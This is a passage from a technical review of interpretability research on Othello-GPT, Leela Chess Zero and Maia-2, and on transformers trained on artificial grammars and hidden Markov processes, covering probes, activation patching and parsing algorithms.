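The rules for choosing legal moves are easier to find. A blog post, *othello gpt 1* (2025), describes neuron L5N415, whose input weights match a board where F2 is empty, F3 is "yours" and F4 is "mine". Its output weights raise the probability of F2, the move this pattern makes legal.

The group that proposed the bag of heuristics searched systematically for such neurons. They counted 1,036 patterns of the form "empty, yours, mine", with one or more "yours" discs in the middle. For 75% of these patterns, at least one neuron in layers 4 to 6 detected, with an F1 score above 0.99, a set of patterns that included the one in question and all made the same move legal. (The count seems to include 76 patterns for the four centre squares, where nobody can play, so the true coverage may be a little higher.) Neurons of this kind in the last layer lowered the probability of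 the move instead of raising it. The group suggests that these last-layer neurons even out the predictions, since every legal move in a random game is equally likely.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues trained a decision tree for every MLP neuron to predict how strongly it fires. Each prediction used up to four yes-or-no questions in a row about what is on a square, which move came last and which discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). When the researchers replaced well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Fixing those neurons at their average values made its predictions much worse, especially in layers 5 and 6.

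They also checked whether each neuron matters for the pattern that its tree describes. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons for one pattern, then compared positions that contained this pattern but not the other with positions that contained the other but not this one. The table shows the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block.

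| Result of switching off the neurons | Move legal through their pattern | Move legal through the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.76% |
| Accuracy on legal moves afterwards | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The neurons clearly matter more for their own patterns. But in about two thirds of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must also compute that it is legal. Singh and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

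Some of the unexplained neurons may follow rules that are too long for these trees. A pattern with three discs to flip involves five squares, and a tree limited to four questions can't check them all. Other neurons may not follow local rules at all. Singh and colleagues point to 2025 work by Jim Maar that identified "flip" circuits, which carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones across the whole board. This is evidence against the view that the network uses only local rules. The circuits also seem closer to the process of rough boards and rough flips described above, with a shared mechanism for passing flips on.

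The network doesn't always need the full board to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues applied the network's final prediction step to the residual stream after every layer, a method called the logit lens, and noted the first layer at which all the top predictions were legal. They compared this with the first layer at which the probe had all 64 squares right. From about move 30, the top predictions often became legal at an earlier layer than the board became correct, and this happened more often as the game went on. The result was similar when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that made the moves legal.

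Late in the game, few empty squares are left and each is increasingly likely to be a legal move, so simpler cues may be enough. But editing the encoded board still changes the network's predictions at this stage. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for the same task, or that it first makes a quick guess and then refines it using the encoded board.

### Do local rules add up to a board?

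A compact procedure like the one in the Othello rulebook can look like a bag of local rules when it runs in parallel. This matters because people who call Othello-GPT a bag of heuristics usually mean that it lacks such a procedure. For example, a short program could find legal moves by looping over every square and direction. If every pass through the loop had to run at once, each would need its own hardware. An observer would see hundreds of small detectors, each tied to one part of the board, and nothing that looked like a loop.

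This is a good defence of the legal-move neurons. A move is legal if at least one of its patterns is on the board, so a complete set of pattern detectors would implement that rule exactly. L1N421, however, fires as if playing A4 captures B4 and C4 whenever they are occupied. That is not a rule of Othello, and the neuron was wrong in 7 of the 44 games in which it fired. "Heuristic" therefore seems right for at least part of how the network computes the board, and less so for how it uses the board.

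Nobody seems to have settled whether the rules for different squares are copies of one another. The neuron L1N421 handles only its own line. If similar neurons did the same job for every other line, a short description would cover them all, and the set would look more like an algorithm. The set would be closer to a list of separately learned correlations if the rules varied across regions of the board. There is no obvious reason for training to produce matching copies, because the network receives each square as an arbitrary label and has millions of spare weights.

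However the network computes the board, it stores the result in a single shared code. Singh and colleagues removed the directions that their probe used for each square at layer 5 and trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which they describe as random, so there was no second linear copy of the board at that point. This counts against the more extreme version of the heuristics view, in which rules lead directly from past moves to the next one without computing the board. A board assembled from guesses still qualifies as a "world model" in the weak sense, which requires only that the hidden state can be recovered. A stricter sense also requires the network to apply the rule that turns each board into the next, and the circuits found so far don't show that.

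### What happens after an illegal move

If a network chooses moves using rules that are usually right, the rules should occasionally fail together and produce an illegal move. When Cao and colleagues had Othello-GPT play 1,000 games by sampling from its own predictions, 885 contained no illegal move, which implies roughly one illegal move in every 500 moves.

Their method for spotting illegal moves without labels, mentioned earlier, compares the residual stream from one move to the next. If z_t is the residual stream after layer 5 at move t, the step length is

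d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖.

They compare this with its average μ_t and standard deviation σ_t at the same point in legal games:

g_t = −(d_t − μ_t) / σ_t.

A step shorter than usual therefore gets a high score. The final score for move t is the average of g over the four steps starting at t, minus its average over the four steps before, multiplied by √2. Unusually short steps tend to follow illegal moves. The overall AUROC was about 0.68 (0.75 with a sparse autoencoder), but it varied by type of violation. On the raw activations, it was 0.76 for moves that outflank nothing but only 0.60 for moves onto occupied squares. At the best threshold, the method caught 66% of illegal moves but also flagged 32% of legal ones.

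The signal doesn't have to come from a check of the rules. A move that outflanks nothing also flips nothing, so the step might be shorter just because the board changes less than usual. This can't be the whole explanation, because a move onto an occupied square should also change little, and the method is worse at detecting those. The score uses the moves that follow, so it reflects how the network continues after a violation as well as how it responds at the time. A linear probe trained with labels did much better, correctly classifying 89% of moves as legal or illegal.

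### Looking ahead in chess

Some chess networks receive the board as input, so finding it in their activations would show nothing, and the interesting question is what else they represent. The most studied is the network in Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a strong chess engine that combines a network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers usually study the network without the search. The network is a transformer with one sequence position for each of the 64 squares, and it outputs a probability for every legal move. It learned to match the results of searches rather than to predict the next token, so its training targets already reflected what happens several moves later.

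In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked whether Leela considers future moves in a single pass. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about the rook move should affect its choice of the knight move.

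They first tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's, then copied Leela's activations on the changed board into its run on the original board, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the squares not involved in the first move, the third move or the change to the board, the largest effect averaged only 0.55.

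One attention head, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves, and Jenner and colleagues identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's square, in puzzles with more than three moves, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases.

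A probe given the first move's destination square predicted the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

Together these results show that Leela represents a move it has not yet made and uses it to choose the current one. It is less clear whether the network steps through the moves in order. It might have learned to recognise that a rook on h4 will give mate if the pawn captures on g6, without ever representing the board after the capture. Patching the square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, which is a little surprising if the network plays out the line. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in these puzzles. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions, since they chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead.

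In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to longer lines. The fifth move had a clear influence in many puzzles, and probes could weakly detect the seventh. In 609 puzzles with two good lines, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other, which suggests that it represents more than one continuation.

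The mechanism varies with the type of puzzle. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed and the third move lands elsewhere. Two other heads matter more when all three moves land on the same square, and no single head stands out when the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. So Leela's look-ahead, like Othello-GPT's board, may come from several specialised mechanisms instead of one general procedure. But L12H12 also helps with the fifth and seventh moves, so at least one mechanism works at several distances.

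### Finding a move and not playing it

A network can look ahead correctly and still choose another move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to Leela to see which move it would choose after each layer. Its Elo rating rose from 1,030 at layer 8 to 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 at the final output. But on some puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the correct move and the final output chose a worse one. The same filters gave 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 of these "forgotten" ones.

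Just under half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate. Most of the correct moves are checks or captures, and 87% of the puzzles involve a sacrifice, but the network chose a quiet move instead in 68% of cases. All the signs of look-ahead were still present, though the effects were somewhat smaller. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it gave the correct move 93% of its weight on average, so the training goal does not explain the network's mistakes.

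They suspected that the last layers favor safe moves, which usually works well in normal games. To test this, they changed the activations at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

That supports the explanation, but making the network favor bolder moves should help with puzzles in general, because their solutions are often sacrifices and attacks. In the main test set of 10,000 puzzles, the same push also let the network solve 34% of those that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to recover. Random pushes did much less, so the direction matters. It isn't clear how many of the recovered solutions came from look-ahead that the network had already done.

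Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network by replacing each attention and MLP layer with a sparse version built from features that people can often interpret. They then removed features one at a time to see which ones affected a given move.

In Lin and colleagues' main example, White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. Features on h7 encoded that White's bishop on d3 supports the queen there, and another feature encoded which squares Black's rook defends. When the researchers copied the rook feature onto h7, as if the rook defended that square too, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. The original low probability came largely from a feature that detects White's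 own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. Removing that feature raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues think the network was giving too much weight to defence, which resembles the preference for safety in the forgotten puzzles.

They also compared the features behind the network's top two moves in many positions. Of the 100 most influential features for each move, the two moves shared about 13 on average, and only about three when the network was confident. The network therefore seems to assess candidate moves largely in parallel. This may be partly due to its design, since it scores each move using only the vectors of the squares the piece leaves and lands on.

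### Playing at a chosen level

Karvonen's chess network estimated the players' strength from their moves. Maia-2, a transformer trained to predict human moves, receives the players' ratings along with the board, so its mistakes vary with the ratings it is given. At low ratings, it may detect less about the position, or it may use the same information differently.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied positions where Maia-2 blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. They trained linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and accuracy for a typical concept varied by only about half a percentage point between ratings. Probes trained at one rating also worked at the others.

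They then retrained only the final layer, which converts the activations into moves, training a separate version for each concept. For ratings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves on new positions from 14.4% to 82.8%. Training the layer only on activations from the highest rating kept most of the gain. Amplifying relevant features from a sparse autoencoder raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

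The retrained layer shows that the activations at low ratings still contain enough information to find the better move. It doesn't show that Maia-2 had found the move and suppressed it, because the new layer learned from examples of best moves, much as a probe learns from labels, and may have computed part of the answer itself. The choice of positions also made the layer's task easier, since Maia-2 can already solve all of them at a high rating. Amplifying features has a smaller effect, but the result is easier to interpret because the original final layer stays in place.

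## Networks trained on artificial grammars

Because linguists disagree about the right trees for real sentences, some researchers write their own grammar and train a network only on strings generated from it. They then know the hidden symbols behind every string and can calculate the best possible predictions.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, wanted grammars that a network couldn't handle with simple shortcuts. An English grammar taken from the Penn Treebank was too easy. Its sentences average 28 tokens, neighbouring words often reveal what kind of phrase they belong to, and a network with only about 100,000 parameters can learn it.

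Their own grammars have seven levels, with a single root symbol at level 1 and the tokens at level 7. Each rule rewrites a symbol as two or three symbols of the next level, so a string can have up to 3⁶ = 729 tokens, though most have between 200 and 350. The five harder grammars have only three symbols at each level below the root, which makes them locally ambiguous. In one grammar, for example, the symbol 8 can become "3 1 1" and 9 can become "1 1". A "1 1" in a string may therefore be a whole 9 or the end of an 8, and the two can be told apart only from the wider context.

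Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks the size of GPT-2 Small on 4.9 billion tokens of freshly generated strings. The hardest grammar probably has more than 2²⁷⁰ strings, so the networks could not have memorised them all. The trained networks usually completed strings without breaking any rules. Their strings were also about as varied as they should be, with an entropy of 269 to 275 bits on the hardest grammar, compared with 268 for the grammar itself.

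### Naming the hidden symbols

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the hidden symbols by training a probe to predict the symbol above each token at every level. The probe is linear, but it uses the activations at all positions in the string, weighted by position. The table gives its accuracy (in %) on the hardest grammar. Level 6 is just above the tokens, and level 2 is just below the root.

| Network | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
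|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2 | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| GPT-2 with attention based on relative positions | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| GPT-2 with fixed, uniform attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Untrained network | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

DeBERTa, a variant of BERT, does slightly better than the next-token predictors near the bottom of the tree and clearly worse near the top. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that about 20 surrounding tokens are enough to fill in a missing one, so training on this task does little to make the model learn the larger structure. If that holds for ordinary text too, the many probing studies of BERT may underestimate how much high-level structure next-token predictors contain.

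Because this probe reads the whole string, it can use tokens that come after the one in question. A stricter probe reads only the activations at the last token of a constituent, the stretch of tokens under a single hidden symbol. This probe accurately identified the symbol in the next-token predictors. These networks therefore store a constituent's symbol at its last token, which is usually the first point where a left-to-right network could have worked it out.

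How much one token attends to another depends mostly on the distance between them, but also on where constituents end. After Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average attention at each distance, the remaining attention was stronger toward tokens at the ends of constituents. It was strongest from the end of one constituent to the nearest constituent end before it.

### Parsing with a table

Allen-Zhu and Li compare these patterns with dynamic programming, the standard way to parse a string when the rules are known. The method splits a large problem into smaller ones and stores each answer to avoid computing it again. In parsing, each stored answer is a value DP(i, j, a), which is true if symbol a can produce exactly the tokens from i to j.

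Here is a small grammar with the tokens x and y:

```
S → A B   | B A
A → x y   | y x
B → x x   | y x x
```

To parse the string "x y x x", start with the shortest stretches and work up:

| Tokens | Content | Symbols that can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | x y | A |
| 2 to 3 | y x | A |
| 3 to 4 | x x | B |
| 1 to 3 | x y x | none |
| 2 to 4 | y x x | B |
| 1 to 4 | x y x x | S, by joining A (1 to 2) and B (3 to 4) |

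Two of these entries don't fit into a parse of the whole string. Tokens 2 to 4 form a valid B, but using it leaves the first x unattached. Such entries stay in the table until a longer stretch shows that they don't fit. Filling in the table takes much less computation than trying every tree, because the number of stretches grows only with the square of the string's length, while the number of possible trees grows exponentially.

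Predicting the next token requires a second table, whose entry DP₂(j, a) is true if symbol a can come directly after the first j tokens. After "x y", an A is complete, and the rule S → A B allows a B to follow. Because B can start with x or y, either token may come next. After "x y x", only x is possible.

Both tables need the same kind of lookup. To join two neighbouring constituents, a network at the end of the later one must fetch what it stored at the end of the earlier one. Attention between the ends of neighbouring constituents would do that, and Allen-Zhu and Li take this attention as strong evidence that the networks largely mimic dynamic programming. They don't identify a particular procedure, because there are exponentially many ways to carry out dynamic programming.

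The evidence for the stored symbols seems stronger than the evidence for the lookups. In the GPT-2 variant with uniform attention, each head averages a fixed number of preceding tokens regardless of their content, so it can't single out the end of a constituent. Yet probes found the hidden symbols in this network just as easily as in standard GPT-2. On the hardest grammar, its predictions were also closer to the true probabilities, with a KL divergence (a measure of mismatch, where 0 is perfect) of 0.0011 versus 0.0046 for standard GPT-2. The best network reached 0.0004. Selective attention to constituent ends may therefore help, but a network can encode the symbols without it. Showing that standard GPT-2 relies on these lookups would require an intervention, such as blocking attention between adjacent ends.

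Networks trained only on correct strings also handled errors poorly. Allen-Zhu and Li corrupted the start of a string by replacing each token at random with a probability of 15%, then tested whether a network could produce a continuation that fit the original. The networks succeeded only about 30% of the time. Adding errors to a tenth of the training strings raised the figure to between 60% and 82%, depending on the kind of error, when the network's output was limited to its most probable tokens. The 30% score suggests that learning to parse doesn't by itself teach a network to correct errors. It isn't evidence that the networks don't parse, because an exact parser might find no tree at all for a corrupted string.

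### Inside and outside probabilities

A table of yes-or-no answers doesn't show how probable each continuation is. Suppose that each symbol in the small grammar uses its two rules equally often, and that a string starts with "y x x". There are two ways to read this:

- "y x" is an A, and the last x begins a B of the form "x x". This has a probability of ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8, and the next token must be x.
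- "y x x" is a complete B. This has a probability of ½ × ½ = 1/4, and the next token begins an A, so it is x or y with equal probability.

The probability that x comes next is therefore (1/8 + 1/8) / (3/8) = 2/3. A network that predicts well has to weight the two readings correctly, whether or not it represents them separately.

The inside-outside algorithm, which James Baker published in 1979, does this kind of calculation for a whole string:

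1. Work upwards from the tokens. For each stretch and each symbol, calculate the inside probability, which is the probability that the symbol produces exactly those tokens. For a longer stretch, try every rule and every place to split it, multiply the rule's probability by the inside probabilities of the parts, and add up the results.
2. Work downwards from the root. For each stretch and symbol, calculate the outside probability, which is the probability of everything else in the string together with that symbol in that place.
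3. Multiply the two numbers and divide by the probability of the whole string. The result is the probability that the stretch really is a constituent of that type.

If every rule has two symbols on its right-hand side, the inside step is

α(A, i, j) = Σ P(A → B C) · α(B, i, k) · α(C, k+1, j),

summed over all pairs B, C and all split points k. For "x y x x", which has a total probability of 1/8, the algorithm gives:

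| Tokens | Symbol | Inside | Outside | Probability of being a real constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 to 3 | A | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 4 | B | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 to 4 | B | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The false leads look as good as the real constituents from the inside. Only the outside step rules them out.

In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) proved that a transformer with a slightly simplified form of attention can run the inside-outside algorithm. In their construction, the vector at each position stores the inside probabilities of the stretches that start or end there. Each layer handles stretches one token longer than the previous layer did. An attention head looks up the position at the other end of the stretch and combines the probabilities stored at the two ends. Computing the outside probabilities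 then takes about as many layers again.

For strings of up to L tokens and a grammar with N nonterminals, this takes 2L − 1 layers, N heads per layer and about 2NL numbers per position. An English grammar from the Penn Treebank has about 1,600 nonterminals, so a 25-word sentence would need 49 layers, 1,600 heads per layer and 80,000 numbers per position. BERT has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 768 numbers per position.

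Most nonterminals are rare, so Zhao and colleagues then kept only the most frequent ones and compressed their probabilities, which reduced the number of heads to 15. The F1 score of the resulting trees fell from 78.8 to 71.3, while a simple baseline that always branches to the right scores below 40. The number of heads is now realistic, but a 25-word sentence still needs an unrealistic 51 layers.

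They also proved that the algorithm gives the best possible predictions of a hidden word if a grammar of this kind generated the text. But a network could reach nearly the same predictions by another method, so they trained some networks and looked inside them.

### Probing for the probabilities

Zhao and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa on strings from the English grammar. These strings have English syntax but no sensible meaning, so neither the network nor the probe can use meaning to infer the tree. This avoids the problem that Hall Maudslay and Cotterell found with probes trained on normal sentences. A linear probe on a 12-layer network recovered trees with an F1 score of 71.3, compared with less than 41 from the word vectors alone. The inside-outside algorithm scored only 81.6 even with the full grammar, because many strings have more than one plausible tree.

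The probes could also estimate the probability that a given stretch of a sentence was a constituent. The table shows the correlation between these estimates and the true values from the algorithm.

| Length of stretch | 12 layers, linear probe | 12 layers, nonlinear probe | 1 layer, linear probe | 1 layer, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
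| 10 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

The single-layer results cast doubt on Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that training may push a network towards approximating the algorithm. One layer cannot build up from short stretches to long ones, yet its correlations are only slightly lower. So most of the correlation must come from something simpler, such as which words are at the two ends of the stretch.

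The training task may be part of the reason. On new strings, the one-layer network had a perplexity of 110.6 and the 12-layer network 106.7, roughly the difference between guessing among 111 equally likely words and guessing among 107. If parsing improves the predictions so little, training only weakly favors a full parser.

### What a transformer can express

Two papers from 2026 ask what transformers can do with a grammar in principle. Neither shows what training will find.

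*Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) studies the task of deciding whether a given grammar can generate a string. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this for every context-free grammar when strings can be arbitrarily long, or even for every language that can be recognized with finite memory.

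They therefore allow two extra resources. Looping runs the same block of layers several times, and padding adds blank tokens to the input as working space. These amounts are enough for a string of N tokens, up to a constant factor:

| Type of language | Repetitions of the block | Blank tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Any context-free language | log N | N⁶ |
| Unambiguous (at most one tree per string) | (log N)² | N³ |
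| Unambiguous, and each rule produces at most one nonterminal | log N | N² |

For 25 tokens, N⁶ is about 244 million and N³ is 15,625. Ambiguity is therefore very expensive, at least for this method.

The number of repetitions can stay small because the method cuts the tree into pieces of similar size, cuts those pieces again, and checks them in parallel, rather than building the tree one level at a time. Some pieces have a gap, as in "this is an S if the missing part is a B", and can be joined with others later. Othello moves can't be combined this way.

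Jerad and colleagues also trained networks with looping and padding. These often did better than fixed-depth networks. The largest gains were 4 to 8 percentage points, on the harder languages.

The limit on fixed-depth transformers doesn't contradict the results of Allen-Zhu and Li, whose strings never exceed 729 tokens. Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, also study grammars with bounded string length, in which every tree has the same depth and every rule for a given symbol has the same length. For such grammars, they specify the weights of a transformer that puts almost no probability on illegal next tokens. The number of layers is proportional to the depth of the grammar, and the transformer stores the symbols of each level in their own linear subspace, where a linear probe could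 find them.

This transformer's attention depends only on position, which fits the good results Allen-Zhu and Li got with attention that ignores content. But the number of neurons grows with the number of possible tree shapes, which rises extremely fast when rules vary in length. A grammar with just three layers of two- and three-symbol rules has 1,872 shapes, so networks trained on seven-level grammars must use a method that needs fewer neurons.

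### Learning from the bottom up

Training never shows a network the hidden symbols, so the network can learn them only from the traces they leave in the data. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (February 2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, work out what those traces could be. Suppose "x y" and "y x" both come from the symbol A. Both pairs will then correlate equally with whatever tends to accompany A elsewhere in the data. A learner can therefore group pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens by what they correlate with, treat each group as a new symbol, and repeat this one level up.

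Parley and colleagues study grammars that mix rules of two and three symbols, so the learner also has to discover where each constituent begins and ends. They describe an algorithm that does this and calculate how much data it needs. The amount grows as a power of the number of rules and the number of symbols, even though the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with their length. Convolutional networks and transformers needed about as much data as the theory predicts.

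The method depends on those correlations. Parley and colleagues note that, in earlier work with fixed trees, learning became virtually impossible when the rules were chosen to remove these correlations. A network's success with a typical grammar therefore doesn't mean it could learn every grammar of the same size. The task also differed from language modelling, because the learner received the correct root symbol for each training sentence.

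A follow-up, *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, November 2026), drops these labels. The transformers see all but the last token of a sentence and learn to predict only that token, whereas an ordinary language model learns to predict the earlier ones too. The grammar has three layers of rules and v = 8 symbols at each level. A fraction f = 1/4 of all possible pairs and triples are legal. The training sentences had all kinds of tree shapes, but the test used only sentences whose rules all have three symbols. About one in 8,000 training sentences is of this kind.

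The loss didn't fall smoothly. It stayed near one level for a while, dropped to the next and stayed there again, and Parley could calculate these levels from the grammar. The last two tokens leave vf = 2 candidates that would complete a legal triple and another 2 that would complete a legal pair. A network that can't tell whether the final rule has two or three symbols must allow for both sets. Some candidates belong to both, which lowers the loss a little:

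ln(2vf) − f ln 2 = ln(vf) + (1 − f) ln 2

After that, each further layer of rules narrows the choice. If N symbols could stand above the final triple, they have 16N rules between them, out of 8³ = 512 possible triples. One of these rules is the right one, so each of the seven wrong tokens has a chance of (16N − 1)/511 of fitting as well. The expected number of candidates is then

N′ = 1 + 7 × (16N − 1)/511,

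and the loss is roughly the logarithm of N′. Starting from N = 2 gives the last two rows of the table. All four values are approximate, because the formulas work best when vf is large.

| Stage | What the network has to use | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | The last two tokens | 1.21 |
| 1b | Also that the final rule has three symbols | 0.69 |
| 2 | The two lowest layers of rules | 0.35 |
| 3 | All three layers of rules | 0.26 |

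Guessing among all eight tokens would give a loss of 2.08. Even without a probe, a loss well below 0.69 shows that the network is using more than the last two tokens and the length of the final rule.

Probes on the 27-token test sentences showed which hidden symbols the network encoded at each stage. At stage 1b it had begun to encode the symbol above tokens 22 to 24, which shows where the final triple starts. The symbol above tokens 19 to 21 became readable at stage 2, and the one above tokens 1 to 9 at stage 3. So the network begins with local rules about neighbouring tokens and builds something closer to a parser later in the same run. A study of only one checkpoint could support either side of the dispute about local rules, depending on whether the checkpoint was early or late.

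### What each layer holds

When every sentence had the same tree shape, a three-layer transformer was enough. A probe at the last position could make the best prediction for stage 1 after layer 1, for stage 2 after layer 2 and for stage 3 after layer 3.

With mixed tree shapes, Parley found a different arrangement in networks with 6 and with 12 layers. The most abstract of the three hidden symbols, the one above tokens 1 to 9, became fully readable by the middle layer. The prediction of the last token then improved step by step over the second half of the network. Parley identifies the first half with the inside pass and the second half with the outside pass.

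The order in which information becomes readable fits the algorithm, but the match is an interpretation. Nobody has edited a hidden symbol in the middle layer to see whether the second half of the network changes as an outside pass would. The 12-layer network also spread the work over twice as many layers as the 6-layer one, although both reached about the same loss. Karvonen's chess networks also took more layers to compute the board when they had more available. The halfway point therefore seems to depend on how training divides the available layers rather than on how many steps the algorithm needs.

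Three-layer networks never reached the final level on mixed trees, even with extra width and about ten million training steps. Parley conjectures that four layers is the minimum for this grammar.

Other studies have found the same order, from small constituents to large ones. *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* (2026) reports that networks trained on next-token prediction contain the information classical parsers use, and that it appears layer by layer, from local to global. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mezard and colleagues (2025) used tree-structured data in which they could control how far correlations reached. Their transformers, which read the whole sequence at once, rebuilt the correlations at one length scale after another and approximated the exact algorithm for finding the tree's root.

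### Hidden states as points in a triangle

Some processes are simpler than a context-free grammar and need only a fixed number of hidden states. A hidden Markov model moves between states at random and emits a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens, so the best predictions depend on a belief state, as they do in poker. Here, though, researchers can calculate the belief state exactly.

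*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process with three states as an example. State S₀ always emits 0 and moves to S₁. State S₁ always emits 1 and moves to S_R. State S_R emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves back to S₀. The output repeats "0, 1, random" endlessly, but an observer doesn't know where in the cycle it begins.

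To update the belief after a token, multiply the probability of each state by the probability that it emits that token, move the result to the state that comes next, and rescale so that the numbers add up to 1. In matrix form, a belief η becomes

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where entry (i, j) of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x and moving from state i to state j, and **1** is a column of ones. After a 1, for example, S₀ is ruled out as the previous state. S₁ contributes 1/3 to S_R, and S_R contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 to S₀, which rescales to 2/3 and 1/3.

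| Tokens so far | S₀ | S₁ | S_R | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next token is equally uncertain after "1 0" and after "0 1", but the beliefs are different. If the next token is 0, they lead to opposite predictions for the token after it.

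Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle, with a corner for each state. The beliefs for this process form a handful of points, while those for Mess3, another three-state process, form an intricate fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream to the three probabilities. The mapped activations formed the same fractal, which emerged gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the map couldn't have produced the fractal by itself.

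In Mess3, different beliefs also give different next-token predictions, which the final layer has to keep apart anyway. For a harder test, Shai and colleagues used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations of these beliefs followed the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they followed differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). This geometry was missing from the final layer and appeared only when they combined the activations of all layers, as expected if the final layer needs only to predict the next token.

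*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes such a representation as something a transformer must have if it minimises its loss. That seems too strong, because a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens and so could recompute what it needs at each position instead of storing a full belief. Shai and colleagues' finding that the belief is stored is therefore more informative. The 2025 paper also explains the figures in the intermediate layers by treating attention as moving information around inside the triangle, and notes that recurrent networks end up with the same final figure.

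Larger problems usually involve several hidden processes at once. Two three-state processes have nine joint states, and a belief over nine states takes eight numbers. If the processes are independent, four numbers are enough, two for each process. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that transformers and recurrent networks split the problem into parts and represent each part in its own subspace. Early in training, transformers did this even when it made their predictions worse, so the split seems to come partly from the architecture and not only from the data. Finding separate parts inside a network therefore doesn't prove that the processes that generated the data are separate in the same way.

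### From artificial grammars to English

In these experiments, probes recover the names of constituents and where they end, with more errors near the top of the tree in the hardest grammar. Probabilities of long constituents are harder to recover. No study here has extracted the grammar's rules from a network's weights, so the evidence is more about the parse of each string than about the grammar itself.

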